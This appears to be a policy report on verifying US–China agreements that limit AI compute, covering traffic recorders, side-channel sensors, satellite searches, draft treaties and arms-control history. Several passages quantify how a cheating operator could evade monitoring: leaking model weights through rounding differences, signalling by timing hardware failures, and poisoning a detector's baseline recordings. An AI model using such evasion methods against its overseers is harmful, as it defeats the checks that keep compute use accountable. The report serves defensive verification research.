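100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes.

That would fill about 45,000 28-terabyte hard drives. At €500 each, they would cost €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Sending several tokens in each packet and compressing the data would greatly reduce the storage needed. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that the recording equipment itself would cost under 0.01% of the data centre's upfront cost if it covers only links to the outside world, and about 0.2–1.5% for links inside it.

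A demonstration device might cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. This estimate excludes the guards, the closed facility, and the work of keeping every program reproducible. Those could easily cost more than the recorder.

### How many records to check

The verifier does not have to check everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is

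1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If 1% of records are false and the verifier checks 300, the chance that it finds no false records is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of catching the operator. The table gives other cases.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
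| 3,000 | Practically 100% | 95% |

Because the formula does not include the total number of records, three hundred checks are as informative about a billion records as about a million. Sampling therefore suits very large data centres.

In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 1% of the capacity is 1,000 chips, more than the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Running at 40% of their peak for a year, those chips would do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twelve times the limit on a training run in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed. To catch a hidden run at that limit, the verifier would have to detect the work of about 80 chips, or 0.08% of the total. A 95% chance of doing so takes around 3,700 checks a year, which still seems manageable.

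The calculation assumes that the operator covers hidden work with false records in proportion to the chip time that work uses, and that a check always exposes a false record. Accidental errors are a bigger difficulty. If one genuine record in 1,000 fails for technical reasons, 3,700 checks will produce about four failures in a year when nobody cheated. A cheating operator could then claim that its own failures were also technical, an objection that readers of Cankaya's draft have raised. The verifier would need to learn the normal failure rate in a trial period, and engineers would have to reduce that rate to well below the level of cheating that matters.

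### What the recording can miss

Re-running a model does not always give the same output. Chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and sometimes changes the word a model outputs. If the facility tolerates small differences, the operator can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could leak about 0.1 bits per token this way. For 200,000 busy chips, that comes to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

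The remedy is to make the re-run exact. The operator would log the software version, how the model was divided among chips, and how many requests each chip was handling at once, so that the facility could add the numbers in the same order. Many systems for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that does so for one of its leading models. A commenter on Cankaya's draft accepted this for inference but argued that training is much harder, because each step depends on the ones before it. Cankaya proposes starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready.

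A cheating operator could send a small result over a slow channel. A cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 hardware failures a day, and by choosing when each one interrupts an answer, the operator could send about 13 bits per failure. The total of roughly 1,250 bits a day is useless for stealing a model, but a prime factor of a 1,024-bit RSA key is only 512 bits long, so 40 failures could send it. On the estimate from September's factoring records, 1% of the cluster would take about five months to find the factor. Recording traffic is therefore a good defence against secretly training a large model but not against codebreaking, which the verifier would have to detect by accounting for the machines' time.

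The operator might also bypass the gateway by sending data over radio or the power cables. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically hold such leaks below a few thousand bits a second but not eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak.

The verifier can abuse the system too. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and read customers' answers by matching the hashes. Putting at least ten tokens into each hash makes this impractical.

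Software that checks records in a closed facility can examine the data itself, which is a big advantage over the classifiers that cloud providers could use. It could check whether a model was trained on pictures of tanks or of tractors. An AI inspector might read the material and release only a verdict of "true", "false" or "unsure". Nobody has shown that such an inspector would withstand a government trying to fool it, and its mistakes would add to the false alarms.

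Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually replace the closed facility. They let an operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. One published system takes 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove that a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, processed 2,048 tokens correctly. That is far too slow to check every request but may be fast enough to check a sample, since a hundred GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. However, these systems do not yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

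### Other ways to watch a known data centre

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, one of which includes traffic recording. The others are security features in the chips, outside sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and states' own intelligence work. They argue that a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, so using several would provide a backup if one failed.

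Outside sensors have done well in small tests. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a detector monitoring one GPU running a small model caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, however, monitors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

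The operator could also spoil the recordings of normal work that the detector compares the chip with. Adding ninety seconds of training to about half an hour of the recordings used to set the alarm level made the detector miss one kind of hidden training, without setting off an alarm. A verifier would have to watch the recordings being made and later test the detector by running disguised training itself. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, one disguise cut detection to between 48% and 88%, but a second test that looked for each update to the model restored it to at least 98%.

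Measuring how much computing took place is harder still. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the energy needed for one operation varies with the data and the length of the numbers. An operator can therefore do its declared work with less energy and use what it saves for hidden work. In the worst case, power readings from Nvidia's A100 chips could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. With extra restrictions, including re-running the declared work, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the figure to 5.9%. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would still leave room for hidden work equal to the capacity of nearly 6,000 chips, so power readings are best used alongside sampled records.

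**Attestation by the chip.** In confidential computing, a chip already uses a secret key to sign statements about its software. It could also show its location by answering messages from servers in known places. At the speed of signals in optical fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. But anyone who extracts the key can make another machine reply in the chip's place. Baker and colleagues think features in the chip could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error. However, China would have to believe that an American designer had left no way to falsify the statements, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei.

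Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari notes that the company designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering. A purpose-built meter would take up less than 1% of the chip, but no working prototype exists. Another option is to put a guard processor beside an existing chip in a tamper-proof case. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

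**Limits on bandwidth.** Scher and Thiergart also suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. For example, each group might be limited to sending out one megabyte a second. On the rough figures used earlier, 128 H100s running a model with 100 billion parameters would produce about 64,000 tokens a second, which would use a quarter of that limit if sent without the extra data that usually accompanies them. To train the same model across several groups, each group would have to exchange about 200 gigabytes with the others at a time, and each exchange would take more than two days.

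The verifier can enforce this limit by inspecting cables, without reading anyone's code. But the limit would also prevent legitimate large-scale training at the site. A single group of 128 H100s could still complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about seven and a half months, so the limit suits an agreement about the largest models much better than one about small military models.

On-site inspectors could start work at once if states let them in. They can count chips, install cameras to check that none are removed, and return without warning. They cannot tell by looking at a rack whether it is training a model or answering questions, but they can confirm that machines are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a shutdown as the last resort when no other method gives enough assurance.

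These six layers of verification are less independent of one another than they appear. Baker and colleagues would use secure computing clusters to analyse data from both network recorders and outside sensors, so two layers could fail together if one side compromised such a cluster. Inspectors, staff and informants are a more independent backup because they do not rely on that equipment.

### Finding undeclared data centres

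A hidden data centre needs AI chips, which few companies besides TSMC can make. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips use, and only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient for new chips, provided that any factory refusing tracking stops production. Chinese factories would also have to accept tracking.

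Existing chips are the bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centres located only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing could reduce the number without a known owner to roughly a million. An inventory would therefore give the verifier an upper limit on the number of hidden chips, but that limit would still allow for ten hidden data centres of 100,000 chips each.

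Satellites can search without anyone's permission. The table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, shows how quickly a site becomes ordinary as it shrinks.

| Size of site | Power | What a satellite could see | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a small building | Very few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
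| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container | A great many commercial buildings |

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study. Its image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. Infrared images also show waste heat, which helps locate a large site but does not reveal what its computers are doing.

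Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres. An office uses much less power at night, while a data centre's demand hardly changes. But smelters and paper mills also use power steadily, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 in the United States alone. The verifier would also have to trust the utility, and a cheating government could order it to falsify its records. A site with its own generators might not appear in those records.

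A government that conceals a site is more likely to avoid detection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out such a government having a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the top of that range would be difficult to hide. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Satellites and power records are therefore not enough to enforce a strict limit on training against a state determined to evade it.

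People may be the best source of information about such sites. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 employees, it would be 18%. In practice, employees' decisions to report are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families, and a small site needs few staff. However, whistleblower programmes are inexpensive and need no new technology, and a single report can identify a site to examine by satellite.

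### What the cloud changes

Hidden sites are less of a concern with commercial clouds, because providers gather chips in large buildings that satellites can see. Providers' billing records also give verifiers a second source of information on how customers used the chips. When the provider and the customer are from different countries, hiding a large job may require both to lie, whereas an army with its own data centre does not need an outside provider's help to hide one.

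Cloud computing makes known sites harder to check. In the single-GPU test, when the recordings of permitted work left out the stage in which a model reads its prompt, the detector flagged all work from that stage, although it was permitted. A cloud has thousands of tenants, so its recordings of permitted work would never be complete. Traffic recording works better for clouds because nobody has to describe the work in advance.

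Someone still has to explain afterwards what the machines were used for. A provider that rents out raw machines may not know what its customer ran, and under confidential computing it may be unable to read the data. The agreement would therefore have to require large customers to keep records and produce them on demand. A start-up that rented 2,000 chips for a month and then closed could not do this. Providers could reduce the problem by putting big AI customers in separate blocks of chips. Cankaya thinks a monitored block for inference could be as small as a few hundred chips, which would leave other customers in the same data centre, such as hospitals and film studios, unmonitored.

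Jurisdiction is a harder problem. In the hypothetical case of the drone manufacturer, engineers in Shenzhen train their model in Malaysia through a provider in Singapore. An agreement between China and the United States would not give either country the right to enter the Malaysian data centre. China could truthfully declare every data centre on its territory and leave this one out. If the parties instead counted work by the nationality of the user, China would have to declare computing in a building it does not control, and the verifier would need Malaysia's consent to check it.

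### Training spread over several sites

Developers usually train a large model by giving each group of chips a different part of the data. Each group calculates an adjustment to the model, and the groups combine their adjustments before the next step. Within one building, the groups combine adjustments constantly over very fast links. Distant sites can instead train separate copies of the model and combine them at intervals.

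The updates to a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes, which would take 160 seconds to send over a line carrying 10 gigabits a second. That delay would be impractical after every training step but manageable every few hours.

Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Together, ignoring losses of efficiency, they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. Scher and Thiergart expect cheaters to split work across small sites like this, and warn that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings. Ten small sites need at least as many chips as one large site, so splitting the work would not hide the fact that chips are missing from the inventory.

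Training across several declared sites raises another problem, because the sites exchange so much traffic that recording all of it would be expensive. An operator could also use such training as cover for sending data to an undeclared site. One reader of Cankaya's draft suggested matching the hashes of data leaving one declared site with those of data arriving at another. Cankaya would record randomly chosen links at times the operator could not predict, and expects that very large clusters will make training across sites unnecessary. That may well be true for honest developers, but a cheat might accept the inconvenience of training across sites to stay hidden.

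### What is ready and what is not

The methods that states could use right away depend mainly on access and people. Most methods for checking computing in detail are still designs or laboratory results.

| Method | Progress by late 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and chip counts | Ready | Governments must grant access |
| Satellite searches | Ready for large sites | Small or disguised sites |
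| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready | Loyalty and fear |
| Bandwidth limits | Need minor changes to existing equipment | They also prevent honest training |
| Recording traffic at the site's edge | Simulated in software; similar parts in use elsewhere | No working device |
| Exact re-running of inference | Demonstrated on individual models | No facility that rivals both trust |
| Current sensors | Tested in a laboratory on single chips | False alarms and spoiled recordings |
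| Detecting training from a whole site's power | Tested on simulated data | No real recordings |
| Tamper-resistant meters in chips | No prototype | Years of development, then replacing old chips |

Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research before anyone could use them. They are still hopeful because giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector who may visit any room without notice needs fewer sensors than one working outside the fence.

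Meters in chips will take longest. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, enough would be in use between 2032 and 2034. A traffic recorder could come much sooner, since engineers can fit it to existing data centres and build it largely from parts already on sale. The obvious next step is a trial on one small cluster, with a hostile team trying to run hidden work and get the results out.

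## Proposed agreements to disclose or limit large-scale computing

A working traffic recorder would let states check promises about computing, but they would first have to decide what to promise. They could notify one another before large training runs, or cap the size of training runs and chip clusters. They could also license companies that sell or use large amounts of compute, or offer access to chips in return for restraint. These proposals differ greatly in ambition, and only the cap has a full draft treaty.

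### Advance notice of large training runs

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above an agreed number of FLOP before it began, and would let the other side monitor it. Developers could still train models of any size, but exceeding the threshold in secret would breach the agreement. Daley does not say where the threshold should be.

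The aim is to reduce surprise, because a government that fears a sudden advance by its rival may start an expensive emergency programme. Both sides might accept some monitoring to avoid that. Each would pass laws requiring AI developers, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A secretariat run by both governments would receive narrow reports on chip use, compare them with inventories of chips, and request a visit if the two didn't match. The governments would agree in advance what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be, and Daley suggests tougher inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets.

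In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Each could check the other's notices because satellites and radar detect a launch within minutes. Outsiders cannot see a training run begin, so a similar agreement on training would depend much more on records that the operator supplies.

Those records have to arrive quickly because a large site can finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. If cloud providers reported every three months, a developer could train a model and copy it to other sites before anyone noticed the missing declaration. Daley therefore wants monitoring during the run and a fast way to challenge suspicious activity. The agreement would also need help from countries such as Malaysia that host foreign developers.

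### A ceiling on training and chip clusters

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 goes much further. They want to stop anyone from building an AI that could destroy humanity. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100s.

Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, a developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues included this limit because 50 to 100 models had already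 passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and people can download many of them.

Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared sites and register the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. If inspectors could not determine what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Cloud computing would make parts of the treaty easier to carry out. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a large monitored data centre, but they could still use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. States outside the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips, though they could still rent monitored ones in member states. Scher and colleagues add that members could withdraw this access too. They also consider a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate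 chips in a third. All three states would have to stop any forbidden research split up in this way. The same rule would apply to the drone manufacturer whose engineers in Shenzhen train a model in Malaysia.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods would otherwise undermine its limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, so the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to fewer than two within two years to have the same effect. They would ban work on more efficient training methods and on training spread over unmonitored sites. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a small team can work on an algorithm with ordinary computers.

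An executive council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and both would have to consent to any decision, including one to hold a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would have to accept more than 20 of these visits a year. However, the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues took the idea, lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it.

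After a breach, the council could call for sanctions or make the violator give up chips, but the veto would prevent it from acting against either of its own members without that member's consent. The treaty would, however, let any party with credible evidence act alone. That party would normally try sanctions first, and as a last resort could sabotage the chips or destroy them in a military attack. The other parties would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to keep that promise after an air strike on one of its own data centres.

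### Licences for providers and large users

Mantellassi and Persi Paoli suggest licensing cloud providers and large users only as a subject for research, and do not specify the threshold, who would carry out inspections, or what the penalties would be. A customer's licence could impose different duties at different stages. For example, a company might need one approval to train a model and another to release it.

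An international agreement on this would require governments to adopt similar rules and check that the others enforced them. The Financial Action Task Force does something like this for money laundering. Its members review one another's laws and banking supervision, and it publishes a list of countries that fall short. A similar body for compute could warn chip exporters about a country that licensed anyone who applied.

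Licensing can restrict a cloud provider's customers, but it does not restrain the government that issues the licences. Chinese officials would license the providers that serve China's army, and American officials would license those that serve the Pentagon. Licensing is therefore better suited to an agreement to keep compute from third parties, such as a state under an arms embargo or an armed group. China and the United States might both want such an agreement, and neither would have to open its own military computing to the other.

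### Access in return for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI chips, which members could make, own and use under supervision. They note that the nuclear treaty has 191 parties, but that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving.

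Help with a peaceful programme can also contribute to a weapon. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Renting out compute gives a supplier more protection against such misuse, because the supplier can end access.

It is also fairly cheap, since 1,000 H100s at $3.50 an hour each would cost about $31 million a year. A country with no AI industry might find this a decent offer, because it could run public services on existing models without building a data centre. But 1,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so the supplier would have to check that the customer was running models and not training them.

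A state that gave up its own chips would worry about losing remote access to computing during an unrelated dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency addresses a similar worry about reactor fuel by storing up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that cannot get fuel on the market. A reserve of chips controlled by several states could offer similar protection.

Access matters less to China because it makes its own chips, but Chinese companies that rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad still benefit from it. The United States could approve more of those rentals under the November 2026 rule in return for notice of China's largest training runs, and withdraw the licences if China stopped giving notice.

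The table compares the four kinds of agreement. Where a proposal leaves a point open, the entry gives the most likely arrangement.

| | Advance notice | Ceiling | Licensing | Access for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Undeclared runs above a threshold | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, unmonitored clusters above 16 H100s, some research | Large-scale sale or use of compute without a licence | Whatever the recipient agrees to give up |
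| Whom it binds | The United States and China, then host countries | All members, with pressure on outsiders | Providers and large customers, through national law | The recipient and the supplier |
| Who inspects | A joint secretariat | A technical body, with separate American and Chinese checks | National regulators | The supplier or an international agency |
| What cloud providers must do | Keep tamper-evident records and report large runs | Register chips, admit inspectors and switch off chips they cannot check | Hold a licence and report large customers | Reserve capacity, meter it and cut off violators |
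| Response to a breach | More inspections or lost market access | Sanctions, then sabotage or military action | Fines or loss of the licence | Loss of access |

### What an inspection gives away

Rivals that both want an agreement may still find no acceptable way to check it. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying. The same access can expose weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if

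access needed for assurance ≤ access the other side can safely give.

A commercial data centre with 50,000 H100 chips might rent machines to a bank, a film studio, an AI developer and a defence ministry. To show that nobody has exceeded a limit on training, the operator might have to disclose how many chips it has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A foreign government could use this information to estimate how fast the host country could assemble a large cluster in an emergency. It might also learn which machines serve the ministry and how the AI developer organises training, which may be the developer's most valuable secret.

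Vaynman and Tristan Volpe look at two features of a technology that affect the problem: how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into civilian industry. A missile silo is an easy case because it looks like nothing else and no business depends on it. A fermenter is much harder because it can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Daley thinks this difficulty, along with political disputes over export controls and defensive research, helps to explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspection system.

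Inspectors at a shared data centre might be able to distinguish a training run that uses 20,000 linked chips for a month from a bank's daily computing. But they could not tell whether the training was for military or civilian use without reading the data. States can therefore verify a limit on scale with much less access than they would need to verify a ban on training for military use. This is a good practical reason to negotiate about scale, even though most governments care more about military purpose.

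Integration is high, but the operator can reduce it. Scher and colleagues propose keeping AI chips apart from other computers where possible, so that inspectors would not need to examine the computers that do much of the bank's work. This would not separate the ministry from the AI developer if both needed the same chips. For military and intelligence sites, the draft treaty allows more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Armies would insist on something like this, but a state that planned to cheat would do so at one of these sites.

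### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960 they had asked for 20 inspections a year, but they had since come down to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three and worried that inspectors would spy.

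Simple arithmetic shows how much the difference mattered. Suppose that there were 50 unexplained tremors a year, that inspectors chose among them at random, and that a visit always exposed a test. With *t* secret tests and *k* inspections, the chance of catching at least one test is

1 − C(50 − *t*, *k*) ÷ C(50, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tremors from *n*.

| Secret tests in the year | Chance of detection with three inspections | Chance of detection with seven inspections |
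|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 28% | 55% |

If the Soviet Union would lose ten times as much from exposure as it gained by cheating, a chance of detection above 10% should deter it. Seven inspections would then deter even a single test, but three would deter only a series of tests. If it would lose twenty times as much, three inspections would deter both. Seismologists could estimate the number of tremors, but they could not measure how much the Soviet Union feared exposure or how much harm one secret test would do.

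The governments never settled on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they would have needed inspectors. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. That limit came into force only in 1990, after they had negotiated new ways to measure the explosions.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes. Gallagher found that technical evidence does not settle what counts as adequate verification. Instruments have known limits, and political leaders decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. They can also exploit the uncertainty. For example, a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, but it would need suitable geology, difficult construction and a way to hide all the other signs of a test. Opponents of a ban could assume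 that a cheating state would manage all of this, while supporters could stress how easily it might fail.

The equivalent for computing is a hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten thought one could hold 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government helped to conceal it. The next table shows how quickly such a site could train a model at 40% of its peak speed.

| Size of training run | With 10,000 hidden H100s | With 100,000 hidden H100s |
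|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 10 months |

This uncertainty seriously weakens a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, because a hidden site could exceed that limit in less than a week. It would matter much less for an agreement to declare runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold that states could easily verify would miss many of the models they most wanted to know about. Any choice between those levels would expose a government to domestic criticism, either for accepting too much risk or for giving away too many secrets.

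As with Khrushchev's three, the question is whether the draft treaty's 20 challenge inspections a year would be enough. They probably would be for suspected sites above 10 megawatts, since few buildings use that much power. But if intelligence agencies had a list of 1,000 ordinary-looking buildings, one of which hid 1,000 H100s, inspectors making 20 random visits would have only a 2% chance of reaching the right one, so they would need an informant or some other lead.

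Daley mainly argues that these difficulties make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI can add to the problem because it helps a monitor not only find a forbidden run but also extract secrets from data that looked harmless when the other side handed it over.

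### Narrower disclosure, joint trials and a smaller aim

Daley's first remedy, which he calls filterability, is to design the checks so that they separate evidence of compliance from all other information. The inspected state could confirm what inspectors had collected, what they had kept and whom they had told.

Even a narrow report can reveal sensitive information if it is repeated. Suppose a cloud provider answers only yes or no when a foreign government asks whether any customer exceeded a certain amount of compute last month. One answer reveals little, but if the government could name a different amount each time, ten answers would narrow the largest customer's use to about a thousandth of the possible range. An agreement would therefore have to fix the amount and the number of questions in advance. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks,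 but nobody has shown that the same methods would work against a hostile state. An agreement also could not stop an intelligence agency from combining the answers with satellite pictures, electricity use and hiring records.

He also wants both sides to test the methods together before their governments take firm positions. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear testing, spending two decades developing and trying out ideas that later became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. This is good evidence that rivals can build a shared technical basis before they reach a political agreement, but weaker evidence that the agreement will follow, since the treaty has still not come into force.

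Two decades would be far too long for AI. Daley proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. The testers would agree in advance on what a cheat might try, disclose their funding, let others repeat the work and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel that both governments trusted could handle the most sensitive results, so that the tests didn't show anyone how to cheat. Opponents could still say the panel was wrong, but they would have to challenge measured results.

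An agreement to give notice of large training runs is less ambitious than a ceiling on them, and it requires less stringent verification. A country that misses a foreign run under a notice agreement loses some warning, but it has remained free to train its own models. Under a ceiling, it would have stopped its own work while its rival went ahead. A country can therefore accept a higher risk of missing a run under a notice agreement. However, notice does not prevent the run. A government that learned its rival was about to train a model capable of crippling cyberattacks could strengthen its defences or speed up its own research, but speeding up would intensify the race.

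### Whether the leader would want an agreement

All of this assumes that both sides want a deal. According to Daley, both would want an agreement on advance notice only if they expected AI development to continue and neither believed that a short lead would become a lasting monopoly. If the leading state thought it could win permanently, it would refuse an agreement that the country behind would welcome, because warning would only help its rival respond in time.

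Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead that short should make an American government doubt that it can win permanently. It might conclude the opposite if it expected AI to start improving itself very quickly, because six months could then be decisive. The case for an agreement therefore depends partly on how quickly AI is expected to improve itself, and experts disagree about that.

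Notice would also reveal more of the leading country's secrets than its rival's. The country with more chips would probably carry out more runs above the threshold, so it would make more declarations than it received. In return, it would get earlier evidence that its rival was catching up. That evidence is probably more useful to a government that doubts its intelligence services than to one that already has good sources.

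A ceiling on training compute would affect the United States and China differently. Scher and colleagues accept that it would give up the American lead, but it might preserve part of that lead, because everyone could keep running existing models, and the United States has better models and more chips to run them on. China might object that the treaty would keep it in second place. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had this weakness. It allowed Japan about three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

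Scher and colleagues think that leaders would accept even heavy losses if they believed that superintelligence might kill everyone, since the winner of the race would die too. This argument is coherent, because a lead has no value if nobody can control what it produces. But the treaty would then depend on both governments holding that belief, and Scher and colleagues concede that in 2025 neither was worried enough to stop. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency, which is close to what Daley proposes.

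At a summit in September 2026, President Trump was reluctant to impose further safeguards on AI because the United States might lose its lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He nevertheless agreed on an alert system with China. This suggests that he will accept communication that requires little of the United States, but is much less interested in limits.

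### Official steps up to December 2026

None of the official steps so far appears to include compute verification. The most important came from the Washington summit in September, where the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement, which calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese version, which calls them an "AI Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" is just the Trump administration's name for AI.

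The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, a few months after the argument over inspections. Each side decides what to tell the other, so a hotline needs no inspectors and is easy to accept, but it is of little use against a state that wants to hide something. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who will staff the new channel or what happens after an alert. Neither side has promised to announce a training run.

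Describing the American aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. Such talks could lead to common safety tests, but these would cover only models that somebody chose to submit, so they would not detect a model trained in secret.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month and agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how this will work. Chip counts and power readings would not help verify the agreement, because a command system uses the same computing power whether or not an officer approves its decisions. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. On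 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

Wider efforts are at an earlier stage. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His call leaves open whether the oversight would extend to data centres. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China had not. The Paris Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says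 it lacks teeth*.

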